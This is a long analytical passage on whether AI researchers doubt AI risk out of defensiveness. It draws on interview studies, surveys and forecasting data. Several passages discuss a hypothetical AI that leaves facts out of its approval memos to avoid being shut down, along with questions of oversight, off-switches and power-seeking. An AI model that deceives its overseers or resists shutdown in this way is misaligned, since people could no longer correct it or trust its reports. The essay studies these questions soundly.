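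The preference for good news fits defensiveness better. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have had an incentive to focus on minor risks, or on risks that didn't threaten their own interests or their employer's. But they point out that funding agencies also ask for "broader impact" statements, and mostly want to hear about benefits. Some authors may have written the kind of statement that had won them grants.

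NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, and another fairly simple one could help distinguish sincere belief from defensiveness. It could ask half of a group of authors to describe the possible harms of their own paper, and the other half to describe those of a similar paper by strangers. People who sincerely think that methods are neutral should give much the same answer whichever paper they are given, while defensive people should find more to worry about in the strangers' work.

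Research on companies has mostly looked for causes other than identity threat. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, names four common barriers to responsible work on AI: the perceived neutrality of technology, a lack of power to act, modularity and organisational culture. Identity threat isn't one of them, though a review can only report what others have studied.

Indifference and defensiveness need different solutions. An indifferent engineer may do much better once somebody gives him the time, the information and the job, but a defensive one would probably use the time to find reassuring arguments. One team that Widder and Nafus heard about made software for detecting whether a picture contains a face, and removed the parts that would have made it easy to identify whose face it was. The team knew that anyone determined enough could put those parts back, but wanted to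 make misuse harder.

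## What researchers say when they hear the argument: 97 interviews and a reading experiment

Researchers wrote almost nothing about losing control of AI in their NeurIPS impact statements, but the conference had not asked them about it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, raised the subject with 97 researchers in one-on-one interviews. Gates presented the argument for AI risk, which many of them had never heard, and discussed their objections with them.

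### The interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers. Forty-five were students, the median age was about 30, and only three were full professors. This weakens the sample as a test of the defensiveness hypothesis, because a second-year doctoral student has less to regret than someone who has spent a career in the field.

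Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which introduces the first eleven transcripts to be published, Gates describes emailing strangers and paying them to take part. Gates, who belonged to the AI alignment community, thought that friendliness and some knowledge of AI had helped the conversations go well. Both probably helped, but people also tend to agree with a friendly interviewer who is paying them.

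Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI system running a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such instructions into a formula a machine can optimise. Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

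A second question was about instrumental convergence. Now the AI must get human approval for any big plan by writing a one-page memo. It notices that people shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves them out. It does this because being shut down would stop it from making a profit, not because anyone gave it a wish to survive. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to behave like this, and whether that was dangerous.

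Neither question specifies how dangerous. A researcher could accept both arguments and expect some bankruptcies rather than the end of humanity.

### How many accepted the argument

Of the 95 people who answered the alignment question, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who carried out the analysis, counted anyone who ever called it valid as agreeing. That makes 55 a generous count, because at most 37 people called the argument valid without also calling it invalid. Changing position isn't a sign of bad faith, since people think aloud in interviews.

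About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of those who hadn't heard of alignment, a little over half, still found the argument valid, compared with roughly three-fifths of those who had heard of it. A gap that small could easily be chance. We would expect a bigger gap if unfamiliarity were the main reason for doubt, although everybody had at least heard Gates's explanation by the time they answered.

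Whether people expected AGI mattered more. Gates described it loosely as AI that could do all current human jobs. Three-quarters said at some point that it would happen, though their dates ranged from within 50 years to more than 200 years away. Believing AGI would happen was nearly a precondition for worrying about the risk, as we would expect if people were following the argument. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation.

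The most common reason for saying "never" was that current progress showed no sign of it. In early 2022 that meant systems like GPT-3, which Gates used as an example. ChatGPT came out that November, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The answers reflect how researchers judged the evidence they had then, and some researchers would surely answer differently now.

### Their commonest objections

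Gates and Shermohammed found five common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument:

1. Researchers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI.
2. People have alignment problems too, so AI may be no worse.
3. Developers will test AI systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
4. Designers won't choose objectives that cause the problem.
5. AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned.

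All five objections are substantive. The first has a good precedent in aviation, where engineers made flying very safe without solving everything in advance. But they did it partly by studying crashes, which works only if people survive the early failures. The comparison with humans is weaker, because a badly behaved person has limited abilities and millions of others can stop them, while the argument is about systems that might outmatch everyone.

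The fifth objection is probably the best. Employees never want exactly what their employers want, and most companies still function. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether a small error in a system's objective causes only a little harm. Russell replied to the sceptics of 2015 that the harm may be large, because a powerful optimiser can push whatever its designers forgot to mention to an extreme.

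The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would choose a better objective and that people, or other AI systems, would oversee the machine. In Gates's story, the company's managers already oversaw the AI, but they approved its plan because it had kept the important facts from them. A researcher who relies on oversight to answer the story needs to explain how overseers would discover facts the AI withholds. A second AI that checks the first might discover them, if it is trustworthy.

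Seventeen people said they were more worried about misuse of AI than about misalignment, and eleven thought other large-scale dangers were greater than AGI. None of the most frequent objections was about the field's funding or reputation. That counts against a crude version of the defensiveness hypothesis, but not a subtler one, since the defensive gamers' criticisms were also about method.

The list is a good guide to what researchers said, but the counts are too rough to show reliably which objection was most common. One person did most of the labelling, with occasional corrections from Gates. The labelling was not blind, and Gates did not check all of it. The first category also mixes quite different ideas.

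### Which researchers were more sympathetic

If identity threat causes the doubt, researchers should resist the argument most when it is closest to their own work. Reinforcement learning is a good test because its reward-seeking systems resemble the goal-seeking machine in Gates's story. But more than 60% of the researchers who said they worked on it called the alignment argument valid at some point. So did most of those working on robotics and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. People working on computer vision and language were more likely to reject it. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning researchers recognize the problem because they have watched systems earn rewards in ways nobody wanted.

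These differences depend heavily on how researchers were classified. Gates and Shermohammed assigned people to research areas once by what they said in the interview and again by their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two methods often gave different results. Most of those classified as deep learning researchers from their interviews did not accept the argument, but 65% of those classified that way from their online profiles did. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) calls the comparisons between research areas "chaotic" and advises against trusting them.

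As for seniority, researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of .37 among 67 people. A correlation that strong would appear by chance about once in 500 tries. Gates looked through dozens of graphs and correlations, so this one might still be a fluke, but it probably isn't.

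This fits poorly with the defensiveness hypothesis, because successful researchers have more of their identity invested in the field. But they may also feel freer to consider strange ideas, or have met more people who worry about AI. Academics and company researchers were about equally sympathetic to the arguments, so the interviews give no sign that researchers with more money at stake are more doubtful. Age also made little difference, and those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, slightly younger. If defensiveness built up over a career, they should have been older, but the sample included so few older researchers that the interviews could easily have missed this effect.

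### Sorting some of the answers

One transcript, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, shows how mixed one person's answers can be. The interviewee, an anonymous computational neuroscientist, had heard of AI safety but not of alignment.

Asked about the alignment argument, the neuroscientist said, "I completely agree," reasoning that society, or even one company, would never agree on what an AI should aim for. Gates had described a different problem, which is that a machine may misunderstand even a single person with clear wishes. When Gates explained this, the neuroscientist agreed with that too. But the word "valid" on a spreadsheet wouldn't show the difference, and others among the 55 may also have agreed with something Gates hadn't quite said.

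The neuroscientist's response to the memo story does not look defensive. They began with a common objection, saying that everything depended on the chosen objective and that it would be ridiculous to have a robot chief executive maximise profit rather than happiness. They then gave the counterargument themselves, saying that even with a better objective one could imagine "very, very, very many pathological circumstances", because simple objectives go wrong in complex systems. Their example was the tiny changes to a picture that can make an image-recognition program give an absurd answer. Gates objected that this was not the same as a machine planning against people. The neuroscientist accepted that, and said the problem would be "much, much, much worse" with general AI. This response does well on the first and third sorting questions because it deals with a premise and then with the reply.

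Another part of the interview looks more self-protective. Early on, the neuroscientist hoped that general AI would arrive sooner rather than later, and said their own work was "hopefully contributing to something along those lines". About 26 minutes later, when Gates asked what would lead them to work on preventing long-term risks, they said they did not think their field was "really contributing to this problem". The second sorting question is whether someone applies the same standard to benefits and dangers. Here the neuroscientist seems to link their work to general AI when general AI sounds exciting, but not when it sounds dangerous.

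It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the first remark was tentative and someone can help explain the brain without bringing a dangerous machine much closer. Gates immediately agreed that computational neuroscience wasn't a large part of the problem. More importantly, the neuroscientist had already accepted that the danger was real. If they were protecting their self-image, they did it by playing down their own part in the danger, as people on the bomb project could.

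The neuroscientist, who doubted that making existing systems bigger would lead to general AI, also volunteered that they didn't want to do that kind of work, "which is maybe biasing my response". Their doubt did extend to AI's benefits. They expected AI to play a smaller role in fifty years than other people imagined, and to leave people about as kind or cruel as they are now.

The written comments in Severin Field's survey are blunter. Field had people read a short text about AI and asked what they found most implausible or problematic in it. One respondent complained that America was copying Europe by imposing "restrictions on AI development" while its enemies pulled ahead. This is a defensive objection by the first and fourth questions, because it concerns what warnings might do to AI development and doesn't answer any claim about the danger. But the motive may be fear of a rival country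 and have little to do with professional pride.

Another respondent wrote that the text's argument extrapolated "naively from a graph", and that anyone with a "scientific brain" knew better. This is rude, but it is a substantive objection to inferring future capability from past progress. The same respondent insisted that trends cannot be used to predict the future at all. If that were right, nobody could use slow progress to predict that AI will stay harmless either.

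### "Something to get to eventually"

Accepting the argument did not usually make people want to work on the problem. Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they wanted to. Three already worked on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and 35 said no. Some of those who said no had other priorities, interests and skills, and felt it was not their problem. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, or thought they were too far from the forefront of AI to be useful. Nearly all of those who were potentially interested wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive.

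The neuroscientist accepted the danger and said that people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty to stand up" to such problems if they arise. But they had their own interests, so for now it was "something to get to eventually". Gates and Shermohammed also noticed that many researchers assumed somebody else, such as the leading companies or the government, was handling the problem. This is diffusion of responsibility again, and it can affect people who fully accept the argument for AI risk.

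Gates kindly mentioned not doing technical safety research either, and told the neuroscientist that "we all do the things that we want to do". This reassurance may have affected what the interviews could reveal. In the gamer experiments, telling people something good about their group stopped the more committed gamers from posting more hostile comments than the rest. An interviewer who keeps reassuring researchers that they aren't to blame might similarly weaken the reaction we want to observe.

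Gates also skipped some questions to avoid annoying people. Gates was less likely to ask researchers about working on alignment if they had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible, and less likely to ask whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated. If anyone in the sample was defensive, it was probably some of these people, so the interviews are missing the most answers from the researchers most relevant to the defensiveness hypothesis.

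### What remained six months later

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

These numbers are surprisingly high for a single conversation, and they fit the idea that many researchers had never considered the argument. They also match what people said at the time. Of the 58 people asked at the end of the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 said yes, and these people were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of .49). People who had found the risk arguments valid were no more likely to report a lasting effect than those who hadn't. The analysis found no good way to predict who would change, though Gates had earlier suspected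 that people established in their careers would be harder to persuade.

On the other hand, Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved. Some may have come away with stronger reasons to doubt the argument. Gates admits that it is hard to know what the lasting effects or the new actions were, and none of the 12 who did something new had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. There was also no comparison group, and researchers who spend an hour discussing the future of their field with a stranger might report a lasting effect whatever the stranger says.

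### Tools and agents

Field drew his survey questions from these interviews. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, then turned the most common ones into nine statements, grouped roughly by Yampolskiy's taxonomy. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

Their answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they thought technical researchers should be concerned. These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Five of the statements show where the groups differed:

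| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
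| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but safety researchers are far more doubtful that we could switch it off. So they seem to disagree mainly about control, which fits the confidence in testing and oversight that Gates's interviewees expressed.

People who wanted AGI soon agreed more with the off-switch statement, averaging 3.4 against 1.8 for those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could sound reasoning, since anyone who believes that AI will be easy to switch off has less reason to delay it. Field asked for both opinions in the same survey, so we can't tell which came first. Neither he nor Gates measured how strongly people identified with their profession. The researchers who studied gamers did measure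 group identity, which allowed them to connect it with criticism.

### Does ignorance explain the doubt?

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature rather than disagreement with it. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. But knowing the term had a correlation of -.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -.40 to -.05.

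The survey also measured whether people knew the term, which isn't the same as understanding the idea. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew instrumental convergence well. Presumably many had worked out the idea for themselves or picked it up from colleagues or films.

Even so, there are three ways to explain the link between knowing the term and worrying.

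Researchers may be unconcerned about AI risk because they know little about it. Gates's follow-up supports this explanation, and so does the fact that 30 people accepted the alignment argument although they had never heard of the subject. But nearly half of those who hadn't heard of it were unpersuaded even after an explanation.

Low concern may also cause ignorance. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to read about its dangers, just as most of us don't read about the dangers of mining asteroids. But people may also avoid a subject because it makes them uncomfortable, in which case their unfamiliarity is a result of defensiveness. When somebody makes the case to them, researchers who simply saw little reason to read about the risks should find it interesting, while those who were avoiding the subject should try to avoid engaging with it.

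Finally, worried people may become safety researchers and learn the vocabulary there. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of Field's sample, but that could be enough to explain the correlation. If knowing the term is unrelated to worry both among safety researchers and among everyone else, the correlation in the whole sample is the product of two others, one between being a safety researcher and knowing the term, and one between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. Field's averages put the second at about -.42. The first would be about .5 if safety researchers averaged 3.5 on his 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged a little over 1. The product, .5 × -.42, would then be -.21, nearly all of the correlation he found.

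The familiarity scores in this calculation are invented but realistic, and they make self-selection the best explanation of Field's result. Also, most of his safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study, so they had probably read much the same things.

Self-selection can't explain as much in Gates's interviews, where only three people already worked on alignment. Gates still found that interviewees who had heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic, fairly consistently across measures. So unfamiliarity probably causes some of the doubt, but much less than Field suggests.

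The most worried people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest. Sceptics could also argue that this should count against their views, if ignorance of alignment research discredits the unworried.

### Five minutes of reading

Field's experiment should have been a better test of the role of unfamiliarity than any correlation, because it assigned the readings at random. Each participant read one of four texts: an essay by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, a vivid account of imminent superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI. The WIRED article served as the baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

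If hearing the argument changes minds, Russell's readers should have changed their views more than WIRED's. Field found that readers became only slightly more concerned, with no clear difference between the texts. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have clearly shown only a large effect. The reading was also meant to take less than five minutes.

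This seems to conflict with the 51% in Gates's follow-up partly because the two studies measured different things. Field compared answers to the same questions, while Gates asked people whether they thought they had been affected, which is a much easier test to pass. Gates also had up to an hour and could respond to each person's objection. Someone who believes that testing will catch any problem, for example, won't learn much from an essay that doesn't discuss testing.

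The choice of text may matter too. In a separate study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates had machine learning researchers rate several readings by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. They preferred a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. The Russell essay that did best in Field's survey ranked in the middle, and the pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who analyze AI risk full-time, ranked last.

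This looks more like distrust of outsiders, or a preference for technical writing, than a refusal to hear bad news. One of the better-liked readings was by Sam Bowman, who worked on language models himself and argued that more of his colleagues should take safety concerns seriously. Few of the other readings challenged how researchers spend their time as directly.

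## Which researchers worry: the survey evidence

The interviews and Field's survey were too small to compare many kinds of researcher, but several other surveys were large enough. If the defensiveness hypothesis is right, researchers with more years, reputation or income tied to the field should worry less than their colleagues, and insiders should worry less than well-informed outsiders. The outsiders must be well informed because people who know little about AI may fear or ignore it for reasons unrelated to the argument for AI risk.

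### A 5% chance of disaster

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). Katja Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, she and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people responded.

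Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave it 5%, and the mean was 9%. Of all respondents, 58% gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%.

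Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random:

| What respondents put a probability on | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

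The second row describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is higher. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large and random, so mentioning control probably pushed the answers up. The answers are rough impressions, and the exact numbers aren't reliable.

The same researchers took the alignment problem fairly seriously. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want, 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But most didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

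The researchers were more doubtful about instrumental convergence. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. That is a specific step in the risk argument, and we would expect doubt there if researchers had thought about the argument and found part of it weak.

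### Years, citations and employers

To see whether people with more invested worry less, Grace and colleagues compared the shares who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
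| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Researchers' answers varied little with their citation counts. Those with 10,000 citations have about as much professional standing to protect as anyone, but they answered much like everyone else.

Time in the field matters a little more, and in the direction you would expect if researchers were defensive. The table also understates the gap, because its groups overlap. The median respondent had spent five years in their area, so for the total to be 57.8%, the newer half would have to be at about 61%, which is 13 points above the veterans. But the groups may be very small. When Grace and colleagues compared forecasts of human-level AI by time in the field, they had only 208 people, and a couple of dozen veterans could easily differ from the rest by chance. Veterans also remember more broken promises,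 which could make them sceptical without making them defensive. Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect, which seems fair.

Company researchers have the most obvious financial stake. Their median answer to the extinction question was 5%, the same as for academics. They were slightly more hopeful about long-run outcomes, giving extremely good ones a 12.75% chance compared with the academics' 10%, but both groups gave extremely bad ones 5%. In Field's survey, the few industry respondents were a little more dismissive than the academics. If income were a major cause of doubt, a clear difference between the two groups should have appeared in the larger survey, which had many times more respondents than Field's.

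Two other differences were bigger. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little, though the two groups gave the same median on the question about long-run outcomes. As with familiarity in Field's survey, the cause could run either way. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave extinction 10%, twice as much as those from Europe or North America. It is hard to see how identity threat would explain this gap. Shorter timelines may explain part of it, since those who had studied in Asia also expected AI to outperform people at everything about eleven years sooner.

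### What changed after ChatGPT

The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 survey after it. Between the two surveys, researchers moved their forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Two widely publicised letters also warned about AI, and governments began to talk about regulating it. Yet the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%.

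Defensiveness could explain why researchers came to see extremely bad outcomes as less likely just as the danger came closer, but not why they also became slightly less confident of extremely good ones. The change in sample may also have contributed, since the second survey was about four times as large and drew on more conferences, although researchers from the original two conferences answered much like the rest.

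All of these answers are now old. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, but it took about three. Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities that badly may also have misjudged its dangers, in either direction.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods, but they seem not to have appeared yet. Some newer evidence suggests that opinion has changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress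 would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The questions are too different to measure a trend. But if researchers really have moved this far while their field was becoming so much richer, technical judgement explains the change better than self-interest does, as with the earlier shift that Selman described.

### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London seem to have found something quite different when they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers online since 2020, including scientists who only use AI as a tool, and analysed 4,260 responses.

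This 3% is compatible with the 5% from AI Impacts, though people have compared them as if one must be wrong. The 5% is a median probability and the 3% is a share of people, so either number could be almost anything without affecting the other. If a hundred researchers all saw a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but all worried more about misinformation because it is already happening, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and University College London would report that 0% were most worried about extinction. If three researchers were certain of extinction and the other 97 were certain it won't happen, AI Impacts would report a median of 0% and University College London would report 3%.

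The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. Together, these five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since a single answer could fall into up to three categories. That is about the same as the largest category, malicious use (11%). Other common answers were misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). So most researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, but more than 3% have the second worry.

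It is still odd to believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about something else. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance is an expected 400 million deaths. Some respondents probably did not mean their 5% very seriously. Others may have meant it but avoided dwelling on it, which is what Bengio thought his colleagues were doing. But people generally treat remote disasters this way. Someone who lives on an earthquake fault can know the odds and worry more about the rent without being defensive.

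Researchers' beliefs about future capabilities made more difference. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. In Gates's interviews, too, researchers who rejected the first step of the argument tended not to worry about existential risk.

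### Insiders and outsiders

The simplest comparison is with the public, and there the second prediction seems to hold. In the University College London survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a government survey the year before.

But the disagreement is mostly about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When choosing likely harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers may be protecting their work by exaggerating its benefits, but on this evidence they don't play down the harms.

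Two surveys from 2025 that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise fit this picture. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. They classed 21% of the scientists as positive, against 4% of the public. But the largest group of scientists, at 41%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The Pew Research Center compared the public with 1,013 AI experts and found the experts more optimistic. But both groups wanted more regulation, which people don't usually ask for when they feel that their profession is under attack.

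The public is not an unbiased judge either. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Presumably this gap did not open because liberals had learned more about neural networks than conservatives had.

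An audience with a special interest in the subject is no better a comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question beforehand. Their median was in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' median, but people who attend such an event were probably worried already. The researchers' mean on the AI Impacts question was 16.2%, more than three times their median, so a minority of them must have given very high numbers.

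The closest thing to a group of informed and disinterested outsiders took part in a forecasting tournament in 2022, whose results Grace and colleagues report. Ezra Karger and others asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
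| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, which goes against the prediction. They were a small group, and their true median could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%, so we can't say much about how they compare with the two groups of risk experts. People who agree to spend months forecasting catastrophes may also be more worried than the average specialist. And superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, which may not help much with forecasts for 2100. But if knowing the field from inside mainly made people defensive, we would not expect the AI experts to be more worried than the superforecasters.

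Also in 2022, a survey asked researchers who work on language whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% said it could, which is a lot for people describing their own profession, though a majority said no. Only about 5% of the people the organisers wanted to reach responded.

### Complaints about the questions

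Several AI researchers told Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey encourages alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had promoted the journal boycott, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

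Dietterich makes a good point about the assumption, but the extinction questions didn't include that assumption, and researchers still gave medians of 5% or 10%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because if a question doesn't say how something would happen, you can't tell whether two people who both answer 5% are thinking of the same thing. Grace concedes part of this in her reply to the critics. The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers many outcomes, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. No one knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying.

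O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Some of AI Impacts' results support them. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job. These should be nearly the same event, but researchers gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

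The tournament's organisers also found that college graduates' estimates of AI risk were nearly a million times lower when they were first given examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Perhaps many machine learning researchers who write 5% also mean only "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which would be an odd answer if they meant a tiny number. These points seem right, but nobody has tried the question with the lightning example and "1 in X" format on AI researchers, and doing so would be cheap.

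Some critics have pointed out that part of the survey's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism. Many people in that movement worry about AI. The funding is a reason to look carefully at the questions, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. Grace says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little need to please anyone.

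These critics named real faults, some of which Grace admits, so the fact that the gamers also attacked the method of a study they disliked is not enough to show that these criticisms are defensive. Most of the faults do not undermine AI Impacts' modest claim that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. Thousands of rough guesses are enough to refute the often-repeated claim that nobody in the field does, which would have been very reassuring if true.

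### The 85% who didn't answer

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI never opened the survey.

We can work out how much this could matter. Among those who answered, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Suppose that only 10% of the people who didn't answer would have said the same. Then the share among everyone invited is

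0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 10% = 5.7% + 8.5% = 14.2%.

So the share would fall from "more than a third of AI researchers" to about one in seven. But even if none of the non-respondents agreed, about a thousand published researchers would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of something like human extinction.

The well-known 5% median is more sensitive to non-response. The median for all researchers is 5% or above only if at least half of them would give 5% or more. Since 58% of respondents did, about 49% of non-respondents, who are the majority, would have to do so as well. If the share giving 5% or more were just ten points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, the true median would be below 5%.

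AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that non-respondents differ little from respondents. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman AI also gave extinction a median probability of 5%. These people had no strong reason to take part except the $50, so they should be fairly similar to the people who ignored the email. If so, it is hard to believe that the true share among non-respondents is as low as 10%.

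On the other side, the 2019 survey that covered publication norms also included the question about long-run outcomes, and the median probability given for an extremely bad one was 2%. A different team ran that survey in a different year, with a similar response rate. Dietterich shows that at least some people refuse because of their views on the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who gave a reason mentioned the consequences they expected such research to have. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that is.

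Non-response makes defensiveness particularly hard to test, because the people with the most invested in the field were less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found industry researchers only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. They may just have been busy. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who ask her to do more work. But if some eminent researchers didn't reply because the subject annoyed them, the survey would miss the defensive ones, and the eminent researchers who did reply would look as worried as everyone else.

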